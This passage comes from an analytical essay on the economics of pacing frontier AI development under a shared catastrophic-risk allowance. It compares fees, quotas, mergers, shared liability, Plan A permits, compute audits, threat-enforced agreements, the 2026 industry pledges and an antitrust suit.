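The fee is in the same units as benefit, so an authority would still have to convert it into money. In those units, doubling a draw for one year is worth 0.69. In the running example, the fee changes as follows.

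| Year | Allowance left | Fee per 0.0001 of hazard | One developer's draw, in millionths a year | Its yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.40 | 168 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 61% | 0.66 | 102 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 37% | 1.08 | 62 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 14% | 2.94 | 23 | 0.67 |

The fee rises as the allowance shrinks because each remaining unit becomes more valuable to everyone. If the authority kept the fee at its opening level, developers would start at almost the right pace. But they would be drawing 44% too much when half the allowance was left, and more than twice the right amount when a tenth was left.

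Setting the fee takes more knowledge than setting a quota. If the authority thought developers discounted at 10% a year when they discounted at 5%, it would charge half the right fee, and the three developers would use 7.5% of the allowance a year instead of 5%. The fee must also rise whenever a developer enters. But the authority doesn't have to decide who deserves a quota, and a newcomer can enter by paying the same fee as everyone else.

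Fees can also fail when people weigh gains and losses differently. Hota and Sundaram (2018), in *Controlling Human Utilization of Failure-Prone Systems via Taxes*, model such people dividing their money between a safe investment and a shared resource that is more likely to fail the more they use it. A higher tax always reduces use if heavier use lowers the return on each unit. But if heavier use raises the return, as on a network that improves with more members, a higher tax can increase use, and there may be no tax rate that achieves the best level. The return on AI services could also rise with use to some extent, since developers build tools for systems that many people already use.

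*Token Taxes*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale, which governments would enforce by monitoring computing power. Its purpose is to replace lost tax revenue and protect living standards. A charge for catastrophic risk would need a different base, because this surcharge would miss internal use, which involves no sale, and would be the same for a harmless model as for a dangerous one.

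### What developers would accept

Free quotas, fees and auctions can all produce the planner's path, but they leave developers with different amounts of money. Ending the race is worth n − 1 − ln n a year to each developer. The fee costs each developer (n − 1)/n a year, while buying all its permits at auction costs the equivalent of 1 a year. The next table shows each developer's net gain compared with the race if the authority keeps the revenue.

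| Developers | Free equal quotas | Fee | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.31 | −0.19 | −0.69 |
| 3 | +0.90 | +0.23 | −0.10 |
| 4 | +1.61 | +0.86 | +0.61 |

Two developers would rather keep racing than pay the fee, while four would be better off even under an auction. An authority could win over reluctant developers by refunding part of the revenue in equal amounts. The refund would not speed up their draws, because it would not depend on how much each had drawn.

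### One owner

A single organization that owned the whole allowance would follow the planner's path without quotas or fees. No one would have to work out which developer had used which part of the allowance, and there would be no reward for speed because the organization would have no rivals.

Even a partial merger helps. If two of the three developers in the running example merge, the total draw falls from 15% to 10% of the remaining allowance a year. Each merging company gains as much as if every draw yielded 36% more. The outsider gains as much as if every draw yielded 172% more, because it keeps drawing 5% a year from an allowance that now lasts longer. So each company would prefer the other two to merge.

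American oil fields had the same problem. Oil flows underground and legally belonged to whoever pumped it up, so owners of neighboring plots drilled too many wells and pumped too fast. The remedy was *unitization*, in which one company operates the whole field and the owners divide the profit. Owners often failed to agree on it, although everyone knew about the waste. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) reports that in 1975 only 20% of oil production in Texas and 38% in Oklahoma came from fully unitized fields.

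The owners disagreed mainly about shares. In *Oil Field Unitization* (1985), Wiggins and Libecap studied seven negotiations in Texas that took between four and nine years. Each owner knew more than the others about its own plot, and those with the best plots held out for larger shares. In the Slaughter field, the owners ended up with 28 separate units. They then spent $156 million on 427 wells along the boundaries to stop oil from moving between units.

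In Wyoming, 82% of production came from fully unitized fields. Much of the oil there lay under federal land, where the government encouraged companies to agree on shares before they drilled. Nobody yet knew which plots were rich, so the companies had less to argue about. AI developers already know roughly who is ahead, and the longer they wait to divide the allowance, the more their negotiations will resemble those in Texas.

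The main drawback of a single owner is concentrated power. No competitor could expose its mistakes or offer a second estimate of its risks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal checks instead. A team separate from the people who manage the risks would quantify the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. A geopolitics division would prepare responses to several emergencies, including an internal power grab. But both groups would belong to the organization they are supposed to restrain. A single owner might also be impatient and use up the allowance as fast as rivals would.

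### Making rivals pay for each other's disasters

Liability makes developers pay after a catastrophe instead of before it. Ordinary liability is weak in this case because the damages can exceed what the responsible company owns. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier companies jointly cover whatever the responsible company can't pay.

Friedman compares possible damages with Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Suppose three companies can each pay $1 trillion.

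| Damage | Victims' losses covered, ordinary liability | Victims' losses covered, shared liability |
|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $2.5 trillion | 40% | 100% |
| $16 trillion | 6% | 19% |

Sharing liability matters most for disasters that one company could not pay for but the whole industry could. If a catastrophe destroyed the companies or the courts, victims could not be compensated this way.

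The effect on the companies' pace is less direct. In the version that Friedman considers cleanest, the responsible company must exhaust its own funds before the others pay anything. It therefore loses the same amount as under ordinary liability, and its incentive to slow down hardly changes. Each company also becomes exposed to the cost of its rivals' disasters, but it would owe its share whether or not it had raced itself. Like the shared loss in Tan's model, this added liability therefore doesn't affect its decision to race.

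Shared liability reduces risk only if companies influence one another's behavior. Friedman expects them to monitor their rivals, agree on audits and share tools that make AI systems safer. A company normally has little reason to give such tools away, but under shared liability, making a rival safer lowers the company's own expected costs. Companies might also form a mutual insurer, as large American law firms have done, and charge riskier members more. Since competition law could discourage such cooperation, Friedman suggests an explicit exemption.

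Each company's share of the bill would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman suggests approximating with a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue. The agency that insures American bank deposits similarly charges banks according to their risk. A company could reduce its share by staying small, but improving its safeguards would reduce it only if the formula also measured them.

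Companies might become careless if they know others will help to pay, but this risk is limited if the others pay only after the responsible company goes bankrupt. Friedman notes that bankruptcy could itself be harmful, for instance if a more reckless buyer acquired the company's technology. Having the others pay before bankruptcy would avoid this, and the responsible company could repay them over time.

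Liability of any kind gives developers a much weaker incentive than the fee when the allowance is small. At the start of the running example, the fee for drawing 0.0001 of hazard is 0.40. If a catastrophe would take away 99% of the yield of all the developer's future draws, the same draw would carry an expected loss of 0.009. Liability that severe would therefore provide about 2% of the incentive needed, because a 1% limit is much stricter than the companies' own losses would justify.

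### Chip and robot permits in Plan A

The most detailed AI proposal with tradable permits is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that recommends a policy called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and companies must publish their AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would trace an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centers that both can inspect. A ceiling on AI capability would rise at the same rate for both countries.

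The plan uses permits to slow industrial growth. Countries cap the production of chips and robots at four times the previous year's level, and companies trade the right to produce within the cap. The United States' limit for 2032 is 80 million robots and chips equivalent to 5 billion Nvidia H100 processors. A robot permit costs around $200,000. According to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the aim is to hold growth to one doubling a year, and the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend. The dividend is $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten.

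The plan may eventually extend permits to consumer hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says this would become necessary if production were on track to roughly double. Manufacturers could also avoid the limit by redesigning their chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

These permits limit how fast chip production grows, while a risk allowance limits total risk. If hazard rose in proportion to chip production and the first year used 1% of the allowance, fourfold annual growth would use 4%, 16% and 64% in the next three years, and the allowance would run out in the fifth. To keep the amount used each year constant, safety research would have to cut the hazard per chip by 75% every year. Plan A relies on the capability ceiling and on research during the delay for such reductions.

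Dividing the permits between countries would raise the Texas problem again. Dividing them by population or by existing industrial robots would favor China, while dividing them by existing AI chips would favor the United States.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of several critiques of the plan, objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what is allowed. When regulators in the scenario disagree about a new training method, the American and Chinese presidents bargain and threaten each other by telephone. This is a serious gap for a permit market, because a quota is only as secure as the process for changing it. The project replied that this loose arrangement would still improve on the present and that it would welcome a better one.

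Surveillance is another concern in the same critique, because under the plan inspectors could read most of what people ask AI systems to do. The plan would guarantee privacy for computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, while the equivalent of up to 100 billion would have no such guarantee. The project replied that the plan would still work if a much larger fraction of computing power were private.

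The policy researcher Séb Krier argued that caps on computing and robots would create "state-administered scarcity rents", since permits are valuable only because officials keep them scarce. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that the project wants a central planner. It argues that public research would let more companies reach the frontier and let anyone check the regulators' evidence. That answers part of the worry about hidden favoritism, but whoever sets the cap would still control a very valuable asset. The 80 million American robot permits alone, at $200,000 each, would be worth $16 trillion.

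A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that governments can count chips and factories far more easily than they can police ideas, so trying to slow research on algorithms would favor the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules. A quota on catastrophic risk would have the same weakness, because that risk is even harder to observe than an algorithm.

### Measuring and attributing draws

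Computing power is the easiest part of a developer's draw on the allowance to measure. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In an example disclosure, 64% goes to research on new capabilities and 19% to serving customers. A cap on capabilities research would shift computing power to serving customers and to safety work. By their rough estimate, a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

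Under this proposal, each company would log every job with details such as the chips, model and data it used. Companies could still disguise some work, such as research, as customer service, and a binding cap would give them a strong reason to do so. In the full version, Dean and Larsen (2026) conclude that basic audits would not withstand this pressure but that stronger ones could limit the error to about 6%.

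If the only mistake were a 6% understatement of computing power, a 1% risk allowance would permit about 1.06% risk. It is much harder to estimate how much risk a given amount of computing power creates. Two companies could use the same chips for the same number of hours and create risks that differ a hundredfold, because one trained a chess program and the other a system that can design viruses. An authority would need risk estimates for each system, and companies know the most about their own systems.

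A developer that reports half its true hazard in effect doubles its quota. If one of the three developers does this, the total probability of catastrophe rises from 1% to 1.33%. If all three do, it rises to 2%. Trade can make the error worse, because it can move permits toward the developers that are best at hiding risk. If each developer's benefit grows with the square root of its true hazard, a permit is worth more to the one developer that underreports. That developer then buys half of all permits instead of a third, and the total probability rises to 1.5% instead of 1.33%.

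Fines can discourage hidden draws only if they rise with the price of permits. If auditors discover a fifth of hidden draws, the fine has to exceed five times the price of the permits the company avoided buying. Since that price doubles every 13.9 years in the running example, a fixed fine gradually becomes too small to discourage them.

Someone must also decide whose quota a system's risk counts against, because one company may train a model, a second retrain it and a third sell it to the public. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models or uses. That approach suits quotas because a company, unlike a model, can hold a quota and pay a fine. The authority could count all the risk it expects a system to create, including through misuse by others, against the original developer's quota.

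The full expected hazard from a model with published weights would have to count against its developer's quota at release, since nobody can recall the copies. If such a model were likely to create a hazard of 0.0002 a year for five years, releasing it would use 30% of one developer's quota in the running example.

The companies' published safety frameworks would be a natural place to report how much of the allowance each company uses, since new laws increasingly build those frameworks into reporting requirements. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, including criteria for how companies analyze risk. Such scores can show whether a company follows good practice, but they don't measure the amount of hazard it creates, which a quota requires.

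Risk estimates will also change. If evaluators found in year 10 of the planner's path that every past draw had been twice as large as recorded, the remaining allowance would fall from 61% to 21% of the original amount. Cutting all quotas equally would punish developers that had saved. Subtracting the correction from the quotas of the developers that made the draws would protect savers and give developers a reason to investigate risks before drawing, but a developer that had used most of its quota might not have enough left to cover it.

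### The prize for speed

Even a perfectly measured quota does not remove the one-time prize for arriving first. In Gan's model, that prize accounts for most of the difference between the race and the common rule.

In the two-year example, if a lead in year 1 is worth as much to a developer as the benefit of the draw itself, and a lead in year 2 is worth nothing, the three developers would draw 10.3 of the 12 units in year 1 from an open pool. With secure quotas of 4 units each, they would draw 8 in year 1, compared with 6 on the planner's path. The quotas hold the total to 12 and end the fear that rivals will take what a developer saves, but the developers still draw too early.

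An authority could add a yearly limit of 2 units to each quota, but it would then have to work out the right pace itself. Secure quotas without a yearly limit make that unnecessary.

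## Binding promises and agreements about future draws

Quotas, fees and liability all need an authority with power over every developer, and no such authority exists for AI risk. Developers could instead promise one another to draw less. In the fish-war model, such promises can restore the planner's path, but only if they last long enough or if developers can see and punish a breach. The results below for the risk allowance are new derivations from the earlier formulas.

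### Schedules fixed at the start

Suppose every developer announces at the start how much it will draw at each future date, and nobody can revise a schedule. If its rivals' schedules add up to A, a developer has S₀ − A to itself. Its rivals cannot react to what it saves, so it plans like a sole owner. Its draws start at ρ(S₀ − A) and fall at the rate ρ. Every developer does the same, so the combined draws of all developers are ρS₀ exp(−ρt), as on the planner's path.

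Amir and Nannerup prove the corresponding result for two countries in the original fish war. They conclude that a regulator could make users submit their planned catches for several years ahead and hold them to those plans. A user whose rivals follow fixed schedules can't do better with a cleverer strategy, so they expect this system to need less monitoring than ordinary quotas, which users often gain by exceeding. For this to work with the risk allowance, a developer that draws 0.001 too much early on must give up 0.001 later. If its rivals bear the shortage instead, it gains by overdrawing.

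Fixed schedules don't determine how the allowance is divided. If one developer announces that it will use 80% in total, the best the other two can do is share the remaining 20%, so an 80/10/10 split is an equilibrium, just as equal thirds is. Each developer therefore wants to announce a large claim first. A developer that owns a share s of the allowance gets [ln(sρS₀) − 1]/ρ, while the race gives it [ln(ρS₀) − n]/ρ. It prefers the race if s is below exp(−(n − 1)), which is 13.5% with three developers, so the two developers with 10% each would be better off without schedules.

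The result also depends on the shared pool being the only link between users. Amir and Nannerup point out that it would not hold if the users also competed in the same market. A one-time prize for arriving first has a similar effect on AI developers. They would choose schedules that start too high, just as they would use secure quotas too early.

More basically, nobody can credibly promise never to change a plan. Amir and Nannerup note that economists now generally regard such a commitment as unrealistic. It might also be undesirable, since a developer that learned in year 10 that its systems were twice as dangerous as it had thought should change its plan.

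### How long a promise has to last

Reinganum and Stokey (1981), in *Oligopoly Extraction of a Nonrenewable Common Property Resource*, examined the length of commitment in its own right. They studied several firms extracting a shared deposit and asked which kind of strategy to assume the firms use.

Suppose that developers sharing the risk allowance fix their schedules for L years at a time and then choose again. Within each period, a developer spreads its draws as a sole owner would, so its only strategic choice is how much to draw in total. Each period is then one step of the yearly model, with a discount factor of β = exp(−ρL) in place of the yearly one. Three developers with a 5% discount rate would behave as follows.

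| Length of each promise | Allowance used in the first ten years | Value to each developer, as a fraction of the planner's path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 41% |
| 1 year | 76% | 44% |
| 5 years | 71% | 57% |
| 10 years | 66% | 69% |
| 20 years | 52% | 82% |
| 50 years | 42% | 96% |
| Forever | 39% | 100% |

Even ten-year promises remove less than a third of the excess use in the first ten years. When the promises expire, every developer can again draw on whatever any of them saved, so each plans to leave little. The expiry date does determine each developer's share, however, because every developer weighs its own draw against the same remaining pool. Identical developers therefore draw equal amounts.

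AI companies' promises about their own conduct are at the top of this table. Anthropic, for example, has issued a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy about every four months.

### Agreements kept by threat

Developers that can revise their plans at any time can still restrain one another by threats, such as the grim trigger in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Cowens and Lewis (1982), in *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution*, analyzed how far a credible threat of retaliation could enforce cooperation among repeated users of a shared resource. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, applied such threats to the fish-war model itself. As Amir and Nannerup describe it, two countries agree on catches that make both better off than they would be as rivals. If either catches more than agreed, both return to rivalry forever.

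In Amir and Nannerup's comparison of the three arrangements, the outcome is, surprisingly, best when users fix their schedules and learn nothing afterward, and worst when they respond only to the current stock. When they also remember past behavior, and so can punish it, the outcome is better than the worst and may match the best.

To find when a threat is strong enough to protect the risk allowance, suppose n developers agree to follow the planner's path and draw equally. Let L now be the time between a breach and the rivals' response, and let β = exp(−ρL) again be the discount factor over that time.

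1. A developer that keeps the agreement draws (1 − β)S/n in the period.
2. If it cheats, its rivals' agreed draws leave it S(1 + (n − 1)β)/n to divide between its own draw and the future. It takes the fraction 1 − β of this amount, so it draws 1 + (n − 1)β times what it promised.
3. Afterward everyone returns to rivalry, in which all n developers together leave only β/(n − (n − 1)β) of the pool each period, compared with β under the agreement.

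Adding up the discounted benefits and canceling common terms shows that cheating does not pay if

β × ln(n − (n − 1)β)/(1 − β) ≥ ln(1 + (n − 1)β)

The right-hand side is the gain from cheating and the left-hand side is the cost of the rivalry that follows. Writing k for n − 1 and dividing both sides by β gives

ln(1 + k(1 − β))/(1 − β) ≥ ln(1 + kβ)/β

Both sides have the form ln(1 + kx)/x, which falls as x rises. The inequality therefore holds when 1 − β is no larger than β, so β must be at least 1/2. The number of developers does not change this threshold. Adding developers gives a cheater more restraint to exploit but also worsens the rivalry afterward, and these effects balance at exactly β = 1/2.

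Rivals must therefore respond to cheating within ln 2/ρ years, which is 13.9 years at a discount rate of 5% and 21 months if all developers discount at 40%. The planner's path uses half of the allowance in that time, so the punishment has to begin while at least half would still be left on that path.

The next table applies the condition to three developers with a 5% discount rate.

| Time until rivals respond | Value to a developer that cheats, compared with 100% for keeping the agreement | Smallest share of the allowance that keeps a developer from cheating |
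|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 16% |
| 5 years | 70% | 23% |
| 10 years | 90% | 30% |
| 13.9 years | 100% | 33% |
| 20 years | 108% | 38% |

The last column shows which unequal agreements can last. A developer with a small share has more to gain from cheating and less to lose from rivalry. If rivals respond within a year, any division that gives each developer at least 16% of the allowance works. If they take 20 years, each developer needs at least 38%, so no division among three developers works because their shares would add up to more than the whole allowance.

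A return to rivalry punishes everyone, so developers don't need to know who cheated, only that the allowance is shrinking faster than they agreed. But a measurement error can look like cheating. If there is a 5% chance each year that a false alarm ends the agreement for good, the agreement's value to each of the three developers falls from 100% to 64% of the value of the planner's path. With a 1% chance each year, it falls to 86%.

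### The temptation to forgive

Permanent rivalry also hurts the developers that impose it. After a breach, all three would do better to restore the agreement than to carry out the threat. A developer that expects the others to restore it has little reason to fear the threat. Cave therefore looked for *renegotiation-proof* agreements, which the users would not want to replace with better ones after a breach. Cave concluded that threats can still make everyone better off than in the fish war, but that repeated or severe breaches limit how much cooperation remains possible.

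Judging from the table, rivals who respond within a year could do this for the allowance by cutting the cheater's share from 33% to 16% while still using the allowance at the planner's pace. The other two would get 42% each, so they would gain from the punishment and have no wish to forgive. This works only once, because the cheater would rather cheat again than accept less than 16%, and leaving its share at 16% after another breach would not deter it. The only remaining threat is open rivalry, which also hurts the innocent developers. This fits Cave's conclusion about repeated breaches.

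Oil producers have used such punishments. According to Amir and Nannerup, the oil cartel OPEC has often struggled to make its members keep to their production quotas, which no higher authority can enforce. Prolonged overproduction has sometimes provoked Saudi Arabia and others to respond in ways that flooded the market. Members exceeded their quotas despite this threat.

### Prizes, outsiders and a short race

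A prize for speed weakens an agreement less than one might expect if developers can win it again every year. At φ = 1 in the earlier model, cheating brings a lead as well as a larger draw, but the race that follows is twice as fast and so more harmful. Three developers must respond to cheating within 10.7 years instead of 13.9.

A lasting lead is more dangerous because later punishment cannot take it away. If rivals need ten years to respond, cheating is worth 90% as much as keeping the agreement, so a lasting lead that increased the yield of all the cheater's draws by 11% would make up the difference. If rivals respond within a year, the lead would have to more than double that yield. Gan similarly argues that equal compliance keeps developers level, so a secret advance by one still improves its chance of winning.

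Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge to adopt the common rule's research share would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. But research shares in that model are constant, so rivals cannot retaliate. The result therefore leaves open whether an agreement backed by a threat of retaliation would hold.

Developers outside an agreement make it harder to keep. If two of three developers agree to act as one while the third keeps drawing 5% a year, the pair must respond to cheating within 5.3 years. With three outsiders, the pair must respond within 2.4 years. The outsiders already use up much of what the pair saves, so the pair has less to lose if its agreement collapses. This applies to any agreement among American companies that leaves out Chinese developers.

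Threats also deter developers only if the race is likely to last long enough for rivals to carry them out. Suppose that the race could end at any time, after 18 months on average, and that the allowance is worth nothing to developers afterward. This adds 67 percentage points to their annual discount rate, so rivals have to respond within about 12 months for the threat to work. Fudenberg and Koh's limits on hidden progress are similar in length, starting at about 11 months for a moderate hazard.

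### What developers promised in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signers worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that OpenAI helped to shape the wording. The signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, and the statement did not bind their employers.

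On September 12, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, without waiting for others. The company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks and called this step key to verifying any promise about pace.

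In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was calling for laws requiring them, as well as risk assessments, testing and speed limits.

The other companies responded within hours, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes their replies. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed toward the right path but the details needed work. None of these replies included a speed or a date. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government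 and said their statements were otherwise "just another bid for regulatory capture".

A developer that holds back alone does worse than it would in the race, so refusing this challenge would not show that a company was insincere. A promise to slow down as long as the others did would be a better test, because the company would lose little by keeping it if the others refused.

On September 29, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI (still listed as xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly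 to set safety standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord has no penalties or speed limit, and Gan notes that it does not require companies to publish their audit results.

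The next table compares these promises on the points that matter for an agreement kept by threat.

| Promise | Who made it | What they promised | Who could see a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Employees, as individuals | Nothing, since it asks governments to act | Nobody | Nothing |
| Replies of September 12 | The leaders of three companies | Support for pacing, with no amount | Nobody, without an amount to exceed | Criticism |
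| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Access for outsiders | The evaluators | A report |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Controls and audits | Auditors and board committees | Repairs inside the company |

These promises are weak mainly because nobody has set a limit on draws, and no company has said what it would do if a rival exceeded one. Slow detection is a lesser problem. Evaluators who work inside a company might notice a change of pace within months, soon enough even for the short race above, but they can't report a breach of a limit that doesn't exist. A binding version would need an agreed schedule of draws, a stated response to overuse, and a way for rivals to learn of a breach, since they can't respond to audit findings that stay inside one company.

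Agreement between governments has advanced even less. In November, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could warn one country about an accident in the other, but it would not show how much risk either was creating. Amodei also argued in his first essay that democracies could do only so much by themselves, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China.

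### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors that agree to hold back may also break the law. On September 18, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, mainly through Amodei's essay and the public replies to it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also cited the July statement as evidence that coordination began earlier. They wanted to represent paid subscribers nationwide, who they said would get less for their money.

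The plaintiffs objected to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. An agreement kept by threat is hard to fit within that distinction, because each developer's restraint depends on what the others do. A company could announce on its own that it will slow down as long as its rivals do, but if the rivals then announce the same, the exchange looks much like the one in the lawsuit.

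The planner's path does not account for customers' interests. To a subscriber, developers that agree to smaller draws look like a cartel restricting output. Subscribers might benefit from the larger draws that the agreement allows later, but someone who pays by the month may not value that.

Antitrust law may allow some of these agreements. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that courts judge certain joint ventures and standard-setting activities by a *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them outright. Gan's model supports treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though it does not show that an exemption would be harmless. Even the regular meetings under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

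Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. At a hearing, Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition.

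Companies would have less need to talk to each other if a public body collected each developer's draws in confidence and published only the industry's total alongside a recommended path. Each company could then decide for itself whether to continue its restraint. The total would be enough to sustain the threat of a return to rivalry, because no one has to identify the cheater to carry out that threat. With only two developers, however, each could subtract its own draw from the total and learn the other's exactly. A court might also still find that the companies had an agreement, because the threat depends on rivals responding to one another, so they would be safer with an explicit exemption.
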